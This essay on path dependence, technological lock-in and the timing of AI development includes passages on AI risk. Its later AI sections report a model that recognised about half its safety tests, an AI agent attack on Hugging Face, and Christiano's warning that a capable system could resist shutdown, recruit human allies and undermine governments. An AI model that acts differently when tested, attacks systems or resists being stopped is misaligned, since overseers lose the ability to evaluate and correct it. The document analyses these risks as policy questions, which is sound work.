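Liebowitz and Margolis think people often defend a weak claim about path dependence and then draw conclusions from a strong one. Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996) calls it hard to quarrel with the idea that the past influences the future. It is much more surprising to claim that the past traps people in choices that they could profitably change. Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three degrees:

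- In first-degree path dependence, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. Someone may part their hair on the left for life because they once happened to do it that way.
- In second-degree path dependence, the choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known this when they made it.
- In third-degree path dependence, people could have avoided the mistake, because somebody knew of a better option and there was a workable way to get it.

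Only the third degree of path dependence supports government intervention. The first involves no mistake to correct. In the second, a government would have known no more than anyone else when the choice was made, and by the time the mistake becomes clear, changing course may cost more than it is worth.

Liebowitz and Margolis set a demanding test for third-degree path dependence. They count the cost of organising a change, so if buyers cannot coordinate cheaply, they do not consider the better outcome to have been available. But a government can sometimes coordinate people at much lower cost than they could themselves. Swedes drove on the left until September 1967, although their neighbours in Norway and Finland drove on the right. No driver could safely change sides alone, but the government moved the whole country to the right in one night. In a referendum twelve years earlier, 83% of voters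 had opposed the change, so it is debatable whether the government was correcting a mistake or imposing an unpopular preference.

### Light-water reactors

Nuclear power is a more serious example than keyboards, because the competing designs differed in cost and safety. Most power reactors use ordinary water, called light water, to carry away heat and slow neutrons so that the chain reaction continues. Other designs use heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, or graphite with a gas coolant.

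Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, considers light-water reactors inferior to other technologies and attributes their success mainly to a head start. The US Navy adopted light water early and spent heavily on developing it for submarines, so it was well established by the time other designs were ready for the civilian market. Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water* says that gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate in the first years of civilian nuclear power, and that the choice of light water owed more to outside circumstances than to the technology itself. A power station on land has plenty of room, so it doesn't need a reactor as compact as a submarine's.

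No one developed the alternatives to light-water reactors as fully, so it is hard to know how much better they would have been. Britain persisted with gas-cooled reactors and had great difficulty with them. It ordered Dungeness B, its first commercial station of an advanced gas-cooled design, in 1965, and the station produced no electricity until 1983. The delay is some evidence against the design, but British engineers had far fewer reactors to learn from than their American competitors. Canada continued to use heavy water successfully, so light water's head start did not rule out every alternative.

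If light water was a mistake, it may have been a second-degree one, since engineers in the early 1950s had little experience with any reactor. Cowan later modelled how companies choose between technologies of unknown merit, and Liebowitz and Margolis classify this work as third-degree path dependence. In the model, each trial improves a technology and shows how good it is, so a central planner might pay for trials that companies would not.

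Suppose a familiar reactor design saves an electricity company $10 million. A new design has a 30% chance of saving $20 million and otherwise saves $5 million, which averages $9.5 million. A company building one reactor would choose the familiar design. But if the industry were going to build fifty more, testing the new design once would cost $0.5 million on average and have a 30% chance of saving an extra $10 million on each later reactor, an expected gain of $150 million. Each company would prefer that another company run the test. If nobody does, the failure is avoidable even though no one knows in advance which design is better, as long as people know that a test would be worth its cost.

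The choice of reactor also affected the spread of nuclear weapons, because each type makes a different route to bomb material easier. Light-water reactors need enriched uranium, which gives countries a reason to build enrichment plants that could also make material for bombs. Heavy-water reactors can run on natural uranium, but operators can usually refuel them without shutting them down, which makes it easier to remove plutonium suitable for weapons. If a different type had become dominant, different countries would probably have found it easiest to build a bomb.

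### Whether the same inventions would arrive anyway

Inventors may be bound to discover every important technology, even if users settle on an inferior version of it. The best evidence is that several people often invent the same thing at about the same time. Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the modern way to produce aluminium in 1886. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office on the same day in 1876.

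The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas searched for cases like these dating from 1420 to 1901. Kelly (2010) quotes their finding that people credited the steamboat to five inventors, and that at least six men claimed to be the first to apply electricity to railways. Kelly sees this as a sign that technology converges. He suggests that if history ran again, the same inventions should appear in a very similar order.

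These cases are good evidence that losing one inventor usually makes little difference, but weaker evidence about the whole sequence of inventions. Inventors who work in the same decade use the same materials and often read the same books, so five steamboats are not five independent pieces of evidence. A list of simultaneous inventions also leaves out those that only one person made and those that nobody thought of. Some inventions arrived long after people had everything they needed to make them. The French doctor René Laennec invented the stethoscope in 1816 by rolling up some paper, which Europeans had used for centuries.

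Kelly distinguishes between making something once and getting people to use it. On The Technium he writes that almost any possible device will eventually exist as a prototype, from jetpacks to glow-in-the-dark cats, but that few will become common. This claim is easier to accept than his claim about the order of inventions, but it is much less useful for predicting the future. For example, rival power sources all existed when motor cars were new. Arthur believes that petrol beat steam partly because one or two petrol engines were temporarily better between 1896 and 1898, when larger manufacturers were choosing what to produce. He cites a 1970 NASA study which concluded that a steam car could weigh about the same as a petrol one and cost no more to fuel. But a paper design has not been through a century of improvement, as petrol engines have, so nobody can be sure that steam would have done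 as well.

The economist Matt Clancy reviewed the arguments on both sides and thinks path dependence is probably strong but has limits. Inventors mostly combine existing ideas, and there are so many possible combinations that they can explore only a few. Those that get an early lead, often by accident, attract most of the later work. On the other hand, only a small share of the combinations may be useful, and people can reach the same law of nature by many routes. Inventors can also look ahead for promising ideas, which biological evolution cannot do. Clancy expects a second run of history would eventually produce most of the major kinds of technology, but at different times, in a different order and with different details.

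A choice can have many alternatives and still matter little. There are about 8 × 10⁴⁷ ways to arrange forty keys on a keyboard, but many of them would work almost equally well. Similarly, nearly every country has adopted electricity, but they use different voltages and plugs, which shows that people can agree on a major technology while keeping different versions of the details for more than a century. Its wide adoption isn't an independent test of whether people were bound to discover electricity, because countries learned about it from one another.

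### How long a technical choice can last

An early technical choice is most likely to last when people benefit from using what everyone else uses, when switching would waste skills or equipment, and when nobody can organise a switch. It also has to remain useful as other technologies change. If any of these conditions fails, even a large lead may disappear.

Railway gauges show how the first three work. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia article on economic history, points out that a gauge becomes more valuable to a railway as more connecting lines adopt it. Many railways in the American South used a wider gauge than most northern lines. In 1886, after months of preparation, their owners moved one rail inwards along about 11,500 miles of track in two days. They could do this because fairly few companies controlled the track, and those companies expected to gain from more traffic. Spain still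 uses a wide gauge on most of its railways, though it has built most of its high-speed lines to the standard gauge.

New technology can also make an old contest irrelevant. VHS beat Betamax in the 1980s, but discs and then online video replaced it, and the last major manufacturer stopped making VHS recorders in 2016. QWERTY outlasted the typewriter because people could use the same skill on a computer, but it would probably disappear if people stopped typing.

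QWERTY has lasted roughly 150 years, which is a poor guide to whether a standard will last for the next several thousand. The table shows how likely a standard would be to last if it had the same chance of replacement every year.

| Chance of replacement each year | Lasts 150 years | Lasts 2,000 years | Lasts 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 47% | 0.004% | Almost 0% |
| 0.1% | 86% | 14% | 0.005% |
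| 0.01% | 99% | 82% | 37% |

A standard in any of these rows could easily reach QWERTY's present age, but their long-term prospects are very different. Historians are also more likely to write about standards that lasted than about those that were quickly abandoned, so the famous cases probably lead us to overestimate how long standards survive.

Some conventions have lasted for millennia. The Babylonians counted in sixties, and people still divide an hour into sixty minutes. France introduced decimal hours and minutes in the 1790s but gave them up within a few years. The order of the letters in the alphabet is more than three thousand years old. Both conventions are harmless, easy to teach and compatible with almost any other technology, and people would gain little by replacing them. People have a stronger reason to change a harmful choice, and they have more chances to do so over a thousand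 years than over ten.

MacAskill argues that rulers or machines could lock in values or political power by deliberately preventing change. Nobody deliberately prevents the QWERTY keyboard from being replaced, so its history is little help in judging his argument.

The order of inventions can also have permanent effects even if no technical choice lasts, because a civilisation might destroy itself in the years between inventing a weapon and inventing the defence against it.

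## Whether to wait, hurry or change the order of development

If a weapon may arrive years before the defence against it, people could delay the weapon, speed up the defence, or try to get through the dangerous years quickly. To choose well, they need to foresee a technology's effects while they can still change its course. David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) explains why they rarely do. People can easily redirect a new technology but cannot foresee its effects, and by the time they understand them, so many people and industries depend on the technology that changing course is slow and expensive. Later writers named this the Collingridge dilemma.

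Collingridge's example was the motor car. Early in the twentieth century, a British royal commission thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. Leaded petrol illustrates the other half of the dilemma. American companies began selling it in 1923, and some doctors soon warned that it would poison people, but they could not yet prove it. By the time the evidence was strong, carmakers had designed engines around the fuel and refineries had invested in making it. Algeria was the last country to stop selling it for cars, in 2021.

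Collingridge advised people to prefer technologies whose faults would show up quickly and cost little to correct, because he did not expect better forecasts to solve the problem. A country unsure about a new kind of power station, for instance, could build a few small ones before relying on them.

### What waiting is worth

Waiting has a value of its own when a decision is irreversible and people will know more later. A government that puts off damming a valley can still dam it next year, but it can't get the old valley back once the dam is built. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed this in 1974 for building on wild land, and called the extra value of keeping the choice open "quasi-option value". Claude Henry independently reached a similar result in the same year.

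Suppose a new technology has a 90% chance of being harmless and yielding 10 in each of two periods, and a 10% chance of causing an irreversible loss of 100. People can adopt it now, or wait one period and then decide.

| Choice | If harmless (90%) | If harmful (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt now | 20 | −100 | 8 |
| Wait, and find out which it is | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Wait, and find out nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

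In the last row, adopting after the wait would be worth −1 on average, so nobody would do it. Waiting is therefore valuable only for what people learn, and its quasi-option value is the whole 9.

The advantage of waiting is small and easy to lose. Adopting now would be better if the possible loss were below 90 or if people could easily reverse the damage. If there were a one in five chance that the wait would teach them nothing, waiting would be worth only 7.2.

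A rival can also remove the advantage. Suppose that there is a probability q that another country adopts the technology during the wait, takes all the benefits and leaves the first country with only its expected loss of 10. Waiting is then worth

9(1 − q) − 10q = 9 − 19q

This is less than 8 when q is above about 5%. A country would have to be about 95% sure that its rival would hold back before it chose to wait.

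But if either country hurries, the two together lose 2, because the one that adopts gains 8 on average and the other loses 10. If both waited, they would have 9 to share. An equal share would be 4.5, which is less than 8, so each would be tempted to break a promise to wait, and they would need an agreement with inspections or penalties.

### Adopting a technology gradually

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model how quickly an economy should adopt a promising but possibly dangerous technology. In the model, industries can switch at different times, and society learns about the danger as it goes. Acemoglu and Lensman find that society should adopt the technology gradually, usually slowly at first and then faster.

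The reason for speeding up is that each year without a disaster is mildly reassuring. Suppose people initially think there is a 10% chance that a technology is dangerous, and a dangerous one would have a 20% chance of causing a disaster in any given year. Their estimate should fall to 3.5% after five years without a disaster and to 1.2% after ten.

Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster improvement in a technology can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. This happens when the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity. Because most of the benefits of a fast-improving technology lie in the future, society gives up relatively little by starting late, while a disaster after widespread adoption would do great damage.

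In this model, companies adopt a new technology too quickly if they do not pay for all the harm they might cause. A rule that treats every industry alike helps but is generally not enough, since the same AI system could do far more damage running a power grid than writing advertisements.

Years without harm are evidence that a technology is safe only if it was used in ways that could have revealed the danger. Ten years of safe use in advertising is little evidence that a technology would be safe in running the power grid. This is the Collingridge dilemma again, because people may have to use a technology widely to find out whether wide use is safe.

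### What delay costs

Whether a delay is worthwhile also depends on whose interests count. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Nick Bostrom counted the interests of everyone who might ever live. Each year's delay in reaching an advanced civilisation would prevent an enormous number of possible lives, but far fewer than extinction would. He calculated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

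Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) considers only people who are already alive, and reaches a very different conclusion. He compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation on a patient who will otherwise die. If superintelligence could cure ageing and disease, people alive today might reasonably accept a high risk of catastrophe to get it in time. On many assumptions, he finds that the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully. He also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

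About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year. Suppose that superintelligence would carry a 20% risk of killing everyone if it came now, and would otherwise save everybody still living. The table gives rough estimates of how far delays of different lengths would have to reduce that risk for more of the people alive today to survive than without a delay.

| Length of delay | Share of today's people who die while waiting | Necessary fall in the 20% risk |
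|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.75% | 0.6 percentage points |
| 10 years | 7% | 6.3 points |
| 20 years | 14% | 13 points |
| 30 years | 20% | Slightly more than the whole 20 points |

On these assumptions, a year's delay is easy to justify if people use it well, but a thirty-year delay would do more harm than good even if it removed all the risk. Nobody knows whether superintelligence would end disease. If it wouldn't, or if future people count as much as present ones, the case for a long delay is much stronger.

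### Bringing protection forward

Differential technology development puts protective technologies first, whereas waiting and hurrying both treat technology as one thing that moves at one speed. Bostrom prefers this approach to a general halt. Sandberg suggests that the earliest example may be the Mohists of ancient China, who tried to talk rulers out of attacking their neighbours. They also spread knowledge of how to defend a city, hoping to make aggressive war impractical.

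He describes three kinds of protective technology:

- Safety technologies modify the dangerous one. In the 1960s the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with permissive action links, which are locks meant to prevent unauthorised use.
- Defensive technologies reduce the harm without changing the basic technology, as seat belts and airbags do for cars.
- Substitutes provide the same benefit with less risk. Clean energy can replace fossil fuels, and manufacturers found replacements for the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

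Timing matters even within one project. Sandberg says that safety features often do little good if engineers add them late. The locks on nuclear weapons are an example. Many officers resented them, the armed forces were slow to fit them, and Sandberg notes that someone may have deliberately set the codes to all zeros.

Encryption is a more encouraging case. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break nearly all the encryption in use today, so government agencies and companies are developing replacements before anyone has built one. The US standards agency published its first set in 2024. The danger is easy to foresee and the remedy acts on it directly, two of Sandberg's conditions for success. There is still reason to hurry, because spies can store encrypted messages now and read them once they have such a computer.

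Protective technologies can also become cheaper as more people use them. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20% each time the total number sold has doubled, so ten doublings cut the price by almost 90%. A government that buys a protective technology while it is still expensive helps make it affordable for everyone else.

Sandberg gives another reason to expect more from speeding up good technologies than from banning bad ones, which is that a ban needs everyone's cooperation, while a good technology may need only one funder. If ten laboratories could each release a dangerous organism, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that at least one releases it is 40%. If ten foundations could each pay for a useful vaccine, and each has only a 30% chance of seeing its value, the chance that at least one pays is 97%.

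### Who decides what counts as protection

People often misjudge which technologies will protect them. Sandberg recalls that Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, expected it to make war impossible. In the 1960s, Soviet officials saw no military value in Pyotr Ufimtsev's work on surfaces that do not reflect radar and let him publish it. American engineers translated his book and used it to develop the stealth bomber.

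Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, doubts that the category of protective technology is clear enough to guide funding. A missile shield looks defensive, but a country that felt safe behind it might be more willing to strike first. An attacker can vaccinate his own side against a disease before spreading it. Nielsen also notes that when Bostrom introduced differential technological development in 2002, he listed superintelligence and surveillance among the technologies worth promoting, because they could reduce other risks. Few people today would call work on superintelligence a safety measure, and many regard surveillance as a tool of tyranny.

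It is also unclear who would carry out the policy. Nielsen says the problem is getting a liberal society, including its markets, to give protective technologies high priority without giving up its liberal values. A company can charge customers for a more capable product, but it may earn little from making everyone else safer. A government could pay for protection, but then officials and technical experts would decide which technologies to favour, and Nielsen thinks supporters of the idea give too little attention to this shift in power. He recommends regular reviews by independent people with different views. These reviews would catch some mistakes, but they leave open who would have the authority to act on the findings.

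In AI safety research, the two kinds of technology can be hard to separate. Researchers designed reinforcement learning from human feedback to make AI models follow human preferences by training them on people's judgements of their answers. According to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton says that this method made the public release of chatbots possible and gave OpenAI a huge advantage over Google. It therefore also intensified the race to build AI.

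### The call to pace AI

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) argues that AI companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a leading AI company, also takes the harm from delay seriously. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that two developments changed his mind: AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He thinks that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it to study and test them. He proposes three steps:

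- Each company gives independent evaluators the same kind of access as its employees.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
- Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same. Elon Musk also supported Amodei, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. That would reduce misuse by customers, but not the danger from a model that escapes or is stolen.

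Amodei's case holds only if a year or two of extra work would make AI much safer and no rival would use the time to overtake. To keep rivals from overtaking, he calls for tighter restrictions on selling advanced chips to China and better protection against theft. A sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), defends the claim that extra work would make AI safer. He argues that building AI is not like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how developers train, test and restrain their systems. If the chance were fixed, a delay would postpone disaster without making it less likely.

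Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race is dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. A leading company has an obvious interest in a slowdown that preserves its lead. This doesn't make Amodei wrong about the danger, but it is a good reason for somebody else to set the limits.

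Companies sometimes pause development on their own. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes how OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks after finding that its Astra model was extremely good at hacking. But a company that pauses risks losing customers, investors and researchers to its rivals. Since 2025, OpenAI has said in its rules that it might relax its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections.

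The tests of Astra also weaken the case for a short pause. Rodriguez says that about half the time the model could tell it was being tested, and that the testers told OpenAI they could not establish whether it was safe. OpenAI released it anyway. In the invented example, waiting was worthwhile only if it was very likely to reveal the danger. If models behave well because they recognise a test, researchers would first have to use part of the pause to find tests that work.

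The blogger Zvi recorded in *AI #195* that by 19 November, when Anthropic's shares were due to go on sale, the company had released another model, Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI and Google had released new models too. Anthropic had also told investors that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI, according to Zvi's *AI #193*. This doesn't prove that Amodei's call had no effect, because he had said that progress would still seem fast. But without an agreed rate of progress, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is pacing itself.

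### Slowing down now to be able to stop later

Paul Christiano made a more urgent argument in the Hinton Lectures in Toronto from 9 to 11 November 2026. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself. He said the chance of an AI takeover was roughly even if companies built AI in the fastest and easiest way, though he had no model behind the figure. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview published a few days later, he gave a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year unless development slows. He thought the risk of a takeover in that year was closer to 10% than to 1%.

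Christiano thinks it may be too late to stop AI development once the danger becomes clear, which is when many people would prefer to stop. Suppose a company wanted to delay its newest system because it was out of control. If China had already stolen the model or the methods for building it, the company would be in a close race and would find it very hard to stop. A capable system might also resist. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports Christiano's warning that such a system could recruit human allies and make it hard for the public to tell whether to blame the AI, the company or the government.

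Christiano would therefore pause progress in algorithms until companies can protect their models and research secrets. He does not expect the problem to go away by itself. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) quotes him as seeing "really no evidence" that progress will slow within four years.

His argument adds a condition to the usual case for waiting. In the invented example, learning that a technology is dangerous is useful only because people can still refuse it. Suppose that full-speed development carries a 50% risk of disaster, and that stopping at the first clear warning would prevent four disasters in five. If an attempt to stop had only a 20% chance of succeeding, the overall risk would be 42%. If better security and regulation raised that chance to 70%, the risk would fall to 22%.

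*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* describes the case for creating the option to slow down, which it calls "building the brakes", as quite strong, even though people alive now would lose out from delay. According to the paper, the hard questions are about which forms of restraint would work in practice.

Christiano's argument assumes that security is achievable and that a clear warning would come while people were still in control. Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, broadly agrees with him but thinks it looks impossible to protect a widely deployed model from a determined government. A model that a company uses only internally has at least some chance of being protected. If nobody can achieve good enough security, a pause that waits for it would never end. Zvi also suspects that many readers doubt a future version of the Hugging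 Face attack could grow into something irreversible. Anyone who doubts that has much less reason to make sacrifices today for the ability to slow development.

### An international prohibition

Some campaigners want governments to forbid superintelligence altogether. In Persuasion, an online magazine, Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI argues for an international ban because he sees no prospect of a technical method for keeping people in control of such systems. He wants the United States to prohibit superintelligence at home and then negotiate an agreement with other countries. Members would inspect each other and use export controls, sanctions and intelligence work to deter outsiders.

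Miotti thinks a ban is enforceable because building advanced AI still requires large-scale industry. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all the most advanced chips, using machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. The data centres use as much electricity as small cities and are visible in satellite images. This meets one of Sandberg's conditions for a successful ban but not the others, because many powerful companies and governments want the technology and no single body could enforce a ban.

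The opportunity may also be temporary, because better algorithms and chips reduce the equipment needed. If a system needed 100,000 chips today and the number fell by two-thirds each year, about 1,200 would be enough after four years. Inspectors could miss a data centre that small. Christiano's proposed pause in algorithmic progress would keep the necessary data centres large for longer. But it would be harder to check than a limit on data centres, because a few researchers can work on algorithms with little visible equipment.

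Supporters of a ban must believe that safety research will not succeed in time, and that the leading countries would rather have no superintelligence than risk losing control of it. Miotti says no country has an interest in a technology that could overpower every government. Governments might accept this but still disagree about whether they could control their own systems.

### The case for keeping up the pace

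President Trump rejected a slowdown in September. Alberto quotes him in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". His administration has accepted some restrictions but objects to slowing AI development while China continues. Miotti writes that it set up voluntary reviews of new models and used export controls to keep foreigners from using two of Anthropic's strongest.

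That objection holds only if China is fairly likely to use the delay to catch up. A 5% chance was enough in the invented example, but the country there had no lead, so any delay let its rival go first. A country that is a year ahead can spend six months on safety and still finish first, as long as nobody steals its work. Zvi thinks people worry far too much about rivals overtaking American companies through ordinary competition and should worry more about theft. If he is right, even a government that cares only about winning should want the security that Christiano recommends, and it would gain little from coming first if it could not control what it had built.

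An agreement would remove the need to guess what a rival will do, but current proposals may make one harder to reach. The Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Amodei does want to restrict China's access to chips, so Chinese officials have some reason to think the slowdown is aimed mainly at China.

In an interview with Tom Reed, Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, says that fewer than ten people, the heads of the companies and the leaders of a few countries, could slow AI development if they all agreed. That is few people to persuade, but any one of them might spoil the agreement. If each of ten people had an independent 80% chance of agreeing, the chance that all of them would agree would be only about 11%. In practice, each would be more willing if the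 others had already agreed, so the first commitments matter.

Other opponents fear that a pause would never end. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI depends on huge investments that rely on momentum. If investors lost confidence, restarting would be difficult, and a pause would probably become an "AI winter", a long period with little money for research. The essay treats never building superintelligence as worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

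Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks there is little danger that development would stop for an extremely long time, because people would not forget a technology with such large benefits. She compares the worry to refusing to let anyone put out a fire on your clothes in case you never get warm again. In her view, too little regulation would be far worse than too much.

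The history of AI supports her view that research would restart. Funding fell sharply in the mid-1970s and again in the late 1980s, but recovered both times. Computers would also keep improving during a pause, as wolajacy accepts, so later developers could do the same work for less money. But each recovery took years, and an international ban might be harder to lift than a loss of confidence among investors. If a pause meant to last two years lasted thirty, it would make little difference to humanity's long-term future, but the benefits of AI would come too late for many of the people alive when the pause began.
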